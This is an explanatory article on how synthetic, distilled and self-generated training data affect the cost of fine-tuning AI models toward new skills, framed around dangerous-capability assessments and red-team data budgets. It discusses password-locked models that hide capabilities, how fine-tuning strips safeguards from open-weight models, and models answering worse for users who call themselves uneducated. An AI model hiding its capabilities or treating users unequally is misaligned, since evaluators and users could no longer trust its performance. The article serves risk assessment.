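# Synthetic and distilled training data and the cost of teaching AI models specialized skills

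## Why do assessments ask how cheaply a model can be taught a skill?

Synthetic training data is text, code or other material that an algorithm generates and developers use to train an AI model. The algorithm is often an AI model, sometimes the same one being trained. In distillation, a different and usually stronger model generates the data. Developers use synthetic data to make models better at specialised work, such as mathematics and programming, because generating it takes less human labour than writing examples by hand.

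People with bad intentions can make the same saving. Researchers who study dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, therefore try to estimate what a model could do after a malicious group had trained it further, and what that training would cost, rather than only testing what it does when asked. In these assessments, the target model is the model being examined, and the adversary is the person or group who might train it for harm.

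### Models, weights and further training

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time, following patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. Its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its network act on one another, store these patterns. Most of the learning happens in pre-training, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

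Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations. A demonstration is a task paired with a worked answer, such as "factorise x² − 5x + 6" followed by the working and the result, (x − 2)(x − 3). Each demonstration shifts the model's weights slightly to make the worked answer more probable, and the shift may also help with quadratics the model has not seen. Reinforcement learning does not need worked answers. The model makes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A checker is anything that accepts or rejects an answer, such as an answer key for mathematics, a suite of tests for code, a person or a second model.

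Cheap training matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download one, train it on whatever they like and run it without filters, and the developer cannot take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over three million downloads a month. The best open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access through an interface, where it can watch for misuse, block requests and withdraw the model. Outsiders may still be able to train a closed model if they steal its weights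 or if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

### What prompting misses

Giving a model a task and looking at its answer doesn't reliably show what the model can do, because a bad answer has many possible causes. The model may refuse, get the format wrong, or give a first draft without checking it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) mention in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A determined adversary would soon get past failures like these.

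METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built its testing guidelines around this problem. METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if a bug fix or a small amount of training data would remove it, and "real" if it has no obvious remedy, as when a model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. METR says evaluators should repair every spurious failure before deciding on a score. It offered the scheme as informed guesswork and had not tested whether failures divide this way. The reason for the repairs is more certain: if somebody could modify the model, the unmodified model's score measures the wrong thing.

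Models can also improve after they are tested. A companion report by METR (2024) suggests a safety margin to cover later improvements, whether they come from the developer or from outsiders who have stolen the weights. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have brought out hidden capabilities in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice on AI requires its signatories to test models with methods that match the abilities of likely misusers, such as fine-tuning.

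### Elicitation and teaching

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score either through elicitation, which brings out a capability the model already has but does not show, or through teaching, which gives it a new capability.

Take the translation of single words from French to English, a task that Greenblatt and colleagues use to explain what it means for a model to have a capability. A model that has read a great deal of French may still respond to the bare word *chien* with a French sentence about dogs, because carrying on in French is what most French text does. An instruction to act as a translator may put this right, and so may fine-tuning on a few word pairs. The model then translates thousands of words that nobody showed it. That is elicitation. Now suppose that somebody invented a language last week. Telling the model to act as a translator achieves nothing, and a few word pairs yield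 a few words. The vocabulary has to come from outside, more or less word by word, and supplying it is teaching. (Pasting a whole dictionary into the prompt would also produce good translations. Greenblatt and colleagues do not count that as evidence that the model had the capability, since the prompt provided it.)

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent capability and a model without it can start from the same prompted score, and that more data improves the score in both cases. The two models differ in how much data they need. *Bits That Count*, a companion study that measures learned information in bits, found that eliciting a latent capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to reach comparable performance, and sometimes only a single example. *Quantifying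 Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between an untouched model and a fully fine-tuned one.

Research on defences provides some evidence of how much training it takes to teach a model a skill. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch on data from which they had removed text on dual-use biology, then tried to teach them that knowledge by fine-tuning. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and 300 million tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides text). Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within several hundred steps. A plausible explanation is that those safeguards only hide knowledge the model already has, which fine-tuning can uncover, whereas the filtered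 models had to learn it. The models were small, though, and the tests were multiple-choice questions on relatively harmless stand-in topics, so the step counts should not be applied to today's strongest systems.

This is why researchers treat the amount of data needed as a measure of risk. If a dangerous capability is latent, people with few resources may be able to bring it out. If the model has to learn it, the barrier is higher and, Donoway and colleagues add, more predictable. The question is nearly always how high the barrier is, because no available barrier is impossible to cross. Casper and colleagues write that an adversary can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can only make this onerous.

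### Standing in for the adversary

Somebody has to try the training before the adversary does. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives this exercise the name "human-bounding elicitation". A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker on the developer's behalf, prompts the target model, equips it with tools and fine-tunes it as an adversary might. The best result it gets then serves as an upper bound on what the adversary could get. ("Elicitation" is a loose word here, since a red team that fine-tunes may well end up teaching.)

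The bound holds only if the red team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for, which Redwood Research treats as a question of labour and skills. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled individually. The contractors are much less capable than the whole open-source community, but they can read about any better fine-tuning method it publishes as easily as the terrorists can, so they keep their lead.

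That comparison is only valid at the time of the test. Weights released in 2026 will still be in circulation in 2029, when methods will be better, and no red team can reproduce three years of research by the whole field. Redwood proposes repeating the test as methods advance, which helps if the developer can still act on a bad result, as it can with closed weights. If the weights are open, a later test is mostly useful for learning how serious the risk has become.

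Besides labour and skills, an assessment needs to specify a data budget, the amount of training data it assumes the adversary can obtain. A brilliant red team with forty demonstrations may achieve less than a mediocre adversary with forty thousand. If the budget is too small, the red team stops short of what a real adversary could achieve, so its result is not an upper bound. If the budget is far too large, the result is still an upper bound but is not very informative, because it may reflect the experts' contribution more than the model's. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), for instance, assumed a skilled adversary with a seven-figure compute budget who could collect data in the relevant field. METR (2025) externally reviewed the method.

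### Counting in expert-written examples

Casper and colleagues mention tokens, steps, compute and effort as other possible units, and they list the lack of one agreed metric among the field's unsolved problems. Compute is an awkward choice because fine-tuning uses so little of it. They note that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Going from 100 steps to several thousand mostly takes more time, because, as O'Brien and colleagues argue, anyone who can run 100 almost certainly has the equipment, code and expertise to run many more.

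Data looked like the scarce resource. O'Brien and colleagues cite the 24,453 documents used in their own experiments, which belong to a larger package of datasets and test questions that cost over $200,000 to make. That total includes the tests, and they guess that a good fine-tuning set alone would cost tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert input. Truly hazardous material might be harder to obtain than this relatively harmless substitute, because an adversary would have to find experts, pay them and trust them not to go to the police.

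Measuring the budget in expert-written examples also helps show whether a lone expert could teach a model the skill or whether it would take a sizeable organisation. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert needs two hours to write and check one worked answer. If a model becomes dangerous after training on 50 of these answers, the adversary needs 100 hours of expert time, which is a few weeks of one person's work. If it takes 50,000, the adversary needs 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years.

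Researchers are unsure how well that number reflects reality. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that data "may become a key bottleneck", and that nobody understands well how the effort put into a hazardous dataset relates to the effect of training on it. In a later paper, Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, wrote that it is unclear to what extent obtaining data is a meaningful bottleneck.

One reason for doubt is that the count assumes people write the examples, and often they don't. In the experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of a skill that the researchers had hidden in a model. The demonstrations for programming and mathematics came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rather than from human experts. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe a shift towards synthetic data that is making the later stages of training less labour-intensive.

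An adversary who holds the target model's weights can have it answer large numbers of practice problems and then fine-tune it on its own answers, known as self-generated data. It is not obvious that this can add anything, since the model could already write those answers. Distillation, which uses answers from a stronger "teacher" model, can add more. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model with reasoning from another of its models, R1, though Bengio and colleagues note that this excludes the cost of pre-training V3.

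An adversary with a good checker can also use a writer that is usually wrong and keep only the answers the checker accepts. If the checker accepts each attempt with probability a, called the pass rate, one accepted answer takes 1/a attempts on average. At a pass rate of 0.1, the 50,000 worked answers that would have occupied experts for 50 years take about 500,000 attempts, which computers can make in parallel. The adversary still has to obtain suitable problems and a reliable checker. This is easy for programming exercises, since many come with tests, but it may be the hardest part for a skill that can be demonstrated only in a laboratory.

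An assessment has to decide which substitutes for expert demonstrations to charge to the data budget and which to count as free. There is a case for treating the target model's own outputs as free, because anyone who has the weights can generate them, and a red team that doesn't use them is weaker than the people it is meant to represent. But filtered outputs also require problems, a checker and the know-how to combine them, none of which come with the weights. A teacher model's outputs are harder to classify, because they may be cheap per page but available only on terms set by whoever runs the teacher. To estimate the cost of any of these substitutes, assessors need to know what the expert's demonstration contributed.

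## What does an expert-written demonstration supply?

A programmer who wants to train a model to write calendar software might write a demonstration that contains a request for a program that gives the date of Easter in any year, her working, and the finished program. An adversary who couldn't hire her might not have to replace the whole demonstration, because the target model may already be able to produce most of it.

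The demonstration shows what the task is and what an answer should look like, in this case a program that takes a year and returns a date. A clear instruction, or a few rough examples that the target model could write itself, can supply much of this information.

An expert-written demonstration also shows a model which of its existing strategies to use. To give the dates of Easter, for example, a model might recite them from memory, or it might work out the calculation and test it on years whose dates it has memorized. If it can do both, the demonstration only has to show the better one. Another model's answers can also do this, and so can a checker, because it will accept more of the attempts that use a good strategy.

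The demonstration may contain facts or procedures that the model lacks. Many books explain how to calculate the date of Easter, so a model has probably learned the method in pre-training. But it has not learned the holiday calendar of one factory, and it cannot work it out through practice. The calendar has to come from a document, a person who works there, or a teacher model that has learned it.

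The expert's authorship also gives some assurance that the program is correct. A test suite containing the dates of past Easters could provide that assurance instead, as can a teacher model, but only as far as the model is reliable.

The number of demonstrations does not distinguish between these four contributions. Researchers have partly separated them by varying who writes the demonstrations and what the model has learned beforehand.

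### Demonstrations for a hidden skill

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues ruled out missing knowledge as a cause of poor performance by hiding skills that their models certainly had. They trained models with about seven billion weights to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned these "password-locked" models on demonstrations, without using the password, and measured how close the models' scores came to their scores with the password.

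One demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill on programming and mathematics problems, and 512 did little better than four. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a whole written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise.

The demonstrations can't have taught the models much mathematics, because training on problems from one area also restored performance in the others, usually even when each area had its own password. The demonstrations seem to have supplied something more general, close to an instruction to answer as well as possible.

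Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, worked less well. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B, probably because they could not fully imitate its mistakes, but they were often far below their ceiling, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Because of the gap, Greenblatt and colleagues thought this method weakened the conclusions anyone could draw from those tests.

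Correct demonstrations could fall short too. On a task that involved explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, training on reference explanations left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well. When the demonstrations came from the strong model whose skill the researchers had hidden, the locked model came very close to the ceiling on every task. So it matters both whether a demonstration is correct and whether the target model can easily produce text like it.

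These numbers probably overstate how well fine-tuning works. On most tasks, the researchers trained a separate copy of the original model for the task, then trained the locked model to imitate that copy whenever it saw the password. This may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. Training by reward, without good demonstrations, also recovered much of the hidden skill in many cases, though less reliably. Hofstätter and colleagues later tested elicitation methods on their own password-locked models and recommended fine-tuning as the preferred method for capability evaluations.

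### Who wrote the small training sets?

By 2025, researchers were using very small training sets to make large improvements in models that had never been locked. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 questions from mathematics and other subjects. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

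A Gemini model from Google, not an expert, wrote those worked answers, and a grading model judged only 53.6% of them correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. They hypothesize that the model they fine-tuned had already been exposed to a great deal of reasoning in pre-training and that fine-tuning "just activates it".

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 817 problems and reached 57.1% on the same competition. They measured the model at 16.5% before this training, well below the figure in *s1*, so the two improvements are not strictly comparable. Their worked answers came from official solutions, human experts and models, including DeepSeek's R1. They kept the correct answers, then selected those with clear structure and frequent checking. Because they pooled the sources, the main result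 doesn't show how much the human experts contributed.

Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size, reached only 10.0% after training on the same 817 examples. Qwen2.5 had better pre-training data, particularly in mathematics and code. The examples evidently did not contain enough mathematics to make up the difference, so the number needed depends on the model as much as on the skill.

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) comes closest to a direct test of whether it matters who writes the examples. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues collected solutions to the same 50 mathematics problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length, and from volunteers who had once competed in mathematics and were now students, professors and engineers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set of solutions and tested each resulting model on 256 competition problems.

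A model trained on QwQ's 50 solutions solved 19.3% of the problems per attempt. Trained on the volunteers' solutions instead, it solved between 3.9% and 5.5%, depending on the draft. Putting 20 of QwQ's solutions in the prompt, with no training, gave 5.4%. The volunteers wrote four drafts, adding false starts, simpler cases and finally a more natural order of discovery, but none of the later drafts did better than the first.

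Du and colleagues suspect that people usually write a solution after finding it, and so leave out the search. They also point to the mixture of personal styles. The fourth draft weakens the first explanation, because it was meant to restore the order of discovery and did not help. Removing phrases such as "but wait" from QwQ's solutions also made little difference. QwQ's text may have been easier for Qwen2.5 to imitate because the two models belong to the same family. That would fit what Greenblatt and colleagues saw with their reference explanations, but the experiment cannot show whether it is true.

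Fifty of QwQ's solutions with wrong answers worked about as well as 50 with right ones (21.2% against 19.3%), so correct final answers were unnecessary in this case. Llama-7B's demonstrations may have given poor results because a weak model's answer can be poor throughout, whereas a strong reasoner that makes a mistake on a hard problem may still show a good strategy for most of the solution. When a demonstration is meant to convey a missing fact, though, a wrong one presumably teaches the wrong fact.

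Du and colleagues repeated the training on QwQ's examples with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion weights, but neither learned to reason in the same way. This and the Qwen1.5 result both suggest that training on the small sets mostly selected a strategy, and that the model had to be capable of carrying it out.

Researchers have also used very small training sets for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 78 examples of software development and research work. It scored 73.5% on a test of such tasks, against 45.1% for GLM-4.5, the best existing model they compared. Sixty of the requests in the examples came from practising developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from records of real code changes. People and a model then worked through the tasks together, and each example records the whole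 collaboration, including the model's reasoning, its tool use and the people's feedback.

### What a small number conceals

Those 78 examples average about 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total. The number of examples therefore makes the dataset sound much smaller than it is, and 78 multiple-choice answers would contain far less text.

The size of the final training set doesn't reflect the work of selecting it. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer about 59,000 questions before choosing their 1,000. Training on a random 1,000 instead gave an AIME score of 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is not clearly better than the chosen 1,000 because the competition has only 30 problems. Selection cut training time from 394 chip-hours to 7, but Gemini still had to write all of the roughly 59,000 answers. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, used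 several models to discard the easy ones, and then examined the solutions themselves. An adversary repeating this work would need few experts to write answers, but would need many problems, other models and some judgement about what makes a good example.

An adversary can also use the same example many times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of weight updates, training repeatedly on a small set of long worked answers substantially outperformed training on a larger set. The reason remains poorly understood, but a red team that makes only one pass through its demonstrations during an assessment may overestimate how many it needs.

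### Counting information instead of examples

Excess description length, a measure from Donoway and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. It estimates how many bits of useful information a model learns from its training data.

The loss measures how badly the model predicted an answer. If the model gave the answer a probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/64 gives 6 bits.

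To calculate excess description length, the researchers put the training examples in order. Before training on each one, they record the model's loss on its answer, and they add up these losses. Once training is over, they measure the model's average loss on new examples of the same kind, called the test loss, and subtract it once for every training example:

excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

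Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example before training on it, n is the number of examples and L is the final test loss. Training may go through the examples several times, but only the first encounter with each one counts towards the sum.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Bob has the questions, and Alice wants to send him the answers in as few bits as possible. The better the model predicts an answer, the fewer bits it takes to send. After each answer, both train their copies on it. The sum of the losses is the length of Alice's whole message. The formula then subtracts the number of bits needed to send the same number of new answers using the finished model, which is what remains unpredictable after training. The difference is how much the model has absorbed.

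An invented case with five examples shows how this separates elicitation from teaching. In both halves of the table, the model starts with a loss of 6 bits and ends with a test loss of 1 bit. The table also shows the result of stopping training earlier.

| Number of examples so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elicitation:** loss before training on the newest example | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
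| Test loss after training on it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Excess description length | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Excess description length per example | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.25 | 1 |
| **Teaching:** loss before training on the newest example | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Test loss after training on it | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Excess description length | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Excess description length per example | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

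For elicitation, the five losses add up to 10, and subtracting five times the final test loss of 1 leaves 5 bits. For teaching, the losses add up to 20, and the same subtraction leaves 15 bits. Both models trained on five examples and improved by the same amount, but the taught model absorbed three times as much information.

The first model learned everything it needed from its first example. Another thousand examples like the last four would leave its total at 5 bits, because each would add 1 bit to the sum of losses and 1 bit to the amount subtracted. Answers with no pattern also add nothing to the total. If the answers are coin flips, the model's loss is 1 bit per answer before training and still 1 bit per new answer afterwards, so the total is zero however long it trains.

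The last row for each model shows the pattern researchers would look for in practice. In elicitation, the information per example falls as the training set grows, while in teaching it can rise for a while, because the model needs several pieces before it can use any of them well. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose separate concepts appear at random. By their formula, a learner that must see all 1,000 concepts, such as the words of an invented language, needs about 7,500 random examples, because the last few take a long time to appear. Someone choosing the examples deliberately could cover every concept in 1,000.

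The small amount of information in each answer may also help explain why the password-locked models needed so many multiple-choice questions. A model guessing evenly among four options gets only 2 bits from each answer, while a worked solution with hundreds of tokens can contain far more.

A few bits of information can still make a large difference. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One demonstration shows it which kind of reply the user wants for this sum and every later one. The model could already add and only needed to learn which of its abilities to use.

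Experiments support the distinction. Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication, a task that had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports both patterns across several model families and kinds of task, including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

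In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) ask how short a program with access to a model's weights can be and still reach a chosen score on a task. The program must include, in compressed form, any training data, new weights or prompt it uses. No method can compute the true minimum, so they look for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit. For some of their tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

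The programs needed to reach the best performance were typically megabytes to gigabytes long after pre-training alone, but several orders of magnitude shorter after the developer's later training. An adversary who starts from a finished model may therefore benefit from much of the developer's work, at least for skills close to the ones the developer trained. Developers work hard to improve the skills tested here, which were mathematics, translation and following instructions, but they have no such reason to improve a hazardous skill.

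### Limits of the measure

Excess description length depends on how the model learns as well as on what the data contains. A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, so the losses fall more slowly and their sum is larger, even if the model ends up the same. The order of the examples also changes the sum. Donoway and colleagues recommend keeping the training method fixed when comparing results, and either using the same order each time or averaging over several orders. So far their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, not training by reward.

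The measure can also mix up two of the things a demonstration supplies. If a model must begin every reply with "The answer is", the early bits will include that phrase. Researchers can reduce the problem by scoring only the answer.

Test loss is an average, so it gives little weight to rare knowledge. A rule that saves 10 bits on 1% of tasks improves the average by only 0.1 bits. Averaging is sensible for scoring general performance, but it could mislead someone assessing a hazardous skill, because a long project may depend on one unusual step.

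Neither measure includes the work of obtaining the demonstrations. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, for instance, count the length of the finished program but leave out the procedure that found it. A yes-or-no answer gives at most 1 bit to a model that considered both answers equally likely, whether the person who supplied it looked it up in a minute or spent a year running a field trial.

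## What can a model learn from its own outputs without outside help?

Researchers have trained models on model-written text for years. Self-Instruct, a 2022 method, built its training data from instructions and answers that a model had generated. In 2026, several groups reported sizeable improvements from fine-tuning a model on its own answers, which is surprising when the answers are unchecked, because the model could already write them.

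Training a model on its own outputs can't teach it facts it has never encountered, such as one factory's holiday calendar. But it might make the model more likely to use a strategy it already has, or store the result of a long calculation so that the model doesn't have to repeat it.

### Why unaltered outputs cancel out

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. Call the probability of token v p(v). Fine-tuning on a token changes the weights in the direction that raises log p(v) fastest. This direction is the gradient, ∇log p(v), a list with one slope for each weight. To find the average effect of training on the model's own draws, multiply each token's gradient by the probability of drawing that token, and add up the results:

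Σ p(v) ∇log p(v) = Σ p(v) × ∇p(v)/p(v) = Σ ∇p(v) = ∇ Σ p(v) = ∇1 = 0

*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why naive self-training gives the model nothing to learn from. Let p(v) be the probability the model assigns to output v. The slope of log p(v) is the slope of p(v) divided by p(v), so multiplying it by p(v) leaves just the slope of p(v). Adding these slopes over all outputs gives the slope of the total probability, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are.

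For example, suppose a model is about to write a loop and gives "for" a probability of 0.7 and "while" 0.3. Training on "for" raises the model's internal score for "for" by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, while training on "while" lowers that score by an amount proportional to 0.7. Since the model samples "for" 70% of the time, the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

The changes cancel only on average. A batch of 100 draws might by chance contain 74 uses of "for", and training on it would make the model slightly more likely to use that word. The result also applies only to the first update. After that the weights have changed, and training on the samples already collected tends to move the model back to where it started.

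Any systematic improvement therefore has to come from a difference between the training text and what the model would normally write. People can create this difference by changing how the model samples, giving it extra material while it writes, or discarding some of its answers.

### Changing how the model samples

Temperature, T, is a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads probability across possible next tokens. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Unlikely tokens become more probable when T is above 1 and less probable when it is below 1. Truncation removes the least likely tokens, for instance by keeping only the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability.

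The table shows an invented case with T = 1.25 and a total of 0.75. At one point in a program only one token is right, and at another three are reasonable. Both points also have ten bad tokens with a probability of 0.01 each.

| | Model's own probability | After temperature | After truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only one right token:** the right token | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ten bad tokens together | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0 |
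| **Three reasonable tokens:** the likeliest | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| The next likeliest | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| The least likely of the three | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Ten bad tokens together | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |

Text sampled with these settings follows the probabilities in the last column, so training on it moves the model's probabilities from the first column towards the last. The bad tokens become less likely in both places. Where there was a real choice, all three options remain, and the two less likely ones gain the most. Nobody tells the model which tokens are bad, so the method relies on bad tokens usually being unlikely.

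Zhang and colleagues at Apple call their version simple self-distillation. They took about 10,000 competitive programming problems, sampled one solution to each, threw out only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They used no tests, reference answers or teacher model. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model with 30 billion weights, improved from 42.4% to 55.3% of problems solved on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, with one attempt per problem. On hard problems it improved from 18.3% to 33.6%. Five other models improved by 2.1 to 7.5 percentage points.

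Their explanation distinguishes "locks" from "forks," matching the two halves of the table. A lock is a point where only one token is correct, such as a later mention of a variable that the program has already named. A fork is a point where several continuations would work, such as the start of a function that could use either a loop or recursion. At a low temperature, the model is accurate at locks but takes the same route at most forks. Raising the temperature adds variety at the forks but also causes errors at the locks. Because the same temperature applies to the whole program, any setting is a compromise. Training can make the model more reliable at locks, so that a higher temperature does less harm.

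Small improvements at the locks can add up. If a program has 100 locks and the model has a 1% chance of error at each, it gets them all right 37% of the time. Lowering the chance of error to 0.5% raises that to 61%. This may partly explain why performance improved so much on hard problems, which tend to need longer programs.

Nearly all the evidence suggests that this is elicitation rather than teaching. The training data contained no information about which solutions were correct. The original model solved 53.5% of the problems at least once in five attempts, close to what the trained model managed in one. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on deliberately bad data, generated at a temperature of 2 with truncation off. About 62% of the answers contained no usable code, and many drifted into multilingual gibberish. The model trained on them still reached 48.1% at the best combination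 of checkpoint and temperature they tried. It can hardly have learned programming from such data. More probably, the training evened out its choices at the forks, while truncation during the test kept the junk out.

The trained model solved 54.1% of the hard problems within five attempts, compared with 31.1% for the original. The original might solve as many with more attempts, so the gain may not reflect a new capability. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the method unlocks latent capability.

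Adjusting the sampling settings alone would not have revealed this capability. The original model scored between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature Zhang and colleagues tried. A red team that tuned the sampling but did no training would have underestimated the model by almost 12 points, even though the training needed only problems and some computing time.

The method doesn't work everywhere. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it on Qwen2.5-7B in *UniSD*, and the average score over six benchmarks fell from 67.9% to 67.3%. They tested their models by always taking the likeliest token, which may explain the difference, because making unlikely tokens rarer helps little if the model never picks them. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, found that training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered code made it worse on two versions of LiveCodeBench. They had sampled at a temperature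 of 0.8, and by the Apple group's analysis, training on samples from below 1 narrows the choice at forks instead of widening it. But Lee and Liang also used a different version of the model from the Apple group, so the temperature may not be the cause.

### Giving the model extra material while it writes

Someone could put a dictionary of an invented language in a model's prompt, collect its translations, remove the dictionary, and train the model to produce the same translations from the sentences alone. The changes no longer cancel, because the model had the dictionary when it wrote the translations but doesn't have it during training. The model can learn real vocabulary this way, but this is teaching, because the knowledge came from the dictionary even though the model wrote every example.

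Researchers call this kind of material privileged context, because the model has it only during training. In UniSD, Jin and colleagues' method, one copy of the model first answers a question without help. A second copy receives the question with a reference answer, often with an explanation, and calculates the probability of each token the first copy wrote. Training then moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. The first copy therefore gets token-by-token feedback on its own mistakes, rather than a single score for the whole answer.

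The second copy's assessment isn't always reliable, so UniSD also runs it with other solved examples in the prompt and gives less weight to tokens on which the results differ. In a sample of 2,000 answers to science questions, the results differed 2.2 times as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

UniSD raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score over the six benchmarks from 67.9% to 73.3%. Half of that increase came from a test of tool use, where the score rose from 61.8% to 77.9%. Adding examples or instructions to the original model's prompt raised the average to at most 69.0%. The trained model solved five of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, one fewer than the original model, so there was no sign of a general improvement in reasoning.

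In self-distillation, the model writes the answers it trains on, but each one comes with a reference answer from elsewhere. The name could therefore mislead someone drawing up a data budget. Reference answers that an expert had to write belong in the budget like any other demonstrations.

A model may also improve without using the reference. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-tested two earlier methods that use privileged context, though not UniSD. One, on-policy self-distillation, trains Qwen3 models on mathematics. These models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. In the original design, the copy being trained answered directly, while the second copy received a reference solution and reasoned at length.

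Adhinarta and colleagues tested these two advantages separately. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, it averaged 19.3% on three competitions before training and 33.1% after training in which the second copy saw the right solutions. The average after training was 33.2% when the second copy saw the solution to a different problem instead, and 44.6% when it saw no solution, so the reference solutions were unnecessary. When the second copy had the right solution but did not reason at length, training barely changed the score. The training was a form of elicitation, in which the model learned to use its long reasoning even in the mode meant for direct answers.

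The other method, self-distillation policy optimization, uses one of the model's own successful attempts as context, along with error messages from tests. Its reported success in programming came from testing the model on its training problems. Adhinarta and colleagues found that the method lowered scores on new problems by 0.5 to 9.9 points across three models, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised them by 2.6 to 4.9. Privileged context always gives the model something to learn, but what it learns may not help on new problems. For Qwen3-8B, the method's first update already pointed away from the direction that would have improved performance on them.

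### Can a model pick out its own good answers?

People can also discard some of the answers before training. If the model itself decides which to keep, the process needs nothing from outside except the questions. (Tests and answer keys, the subject of the next section, can make the decision more reliably where they exist.) Self-selection works only if the model is better at recognising good answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

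gap = J(answers after selection) − J(all answers)

Here J is the average score. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, J is simply the accuracy.

Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then checks its answers and accepts 30 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The accepted answers have an accuracy of 30/45, or 0.67, so the gap between their accuracy and the original accuracy is 0.67 − 0.40 = 0.27. If the model had instead accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, 20 of the 50 accepted answers would be right, and the gap would be zero. The model can make many mistakes as a checker and still produce a positive gap, as long as it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

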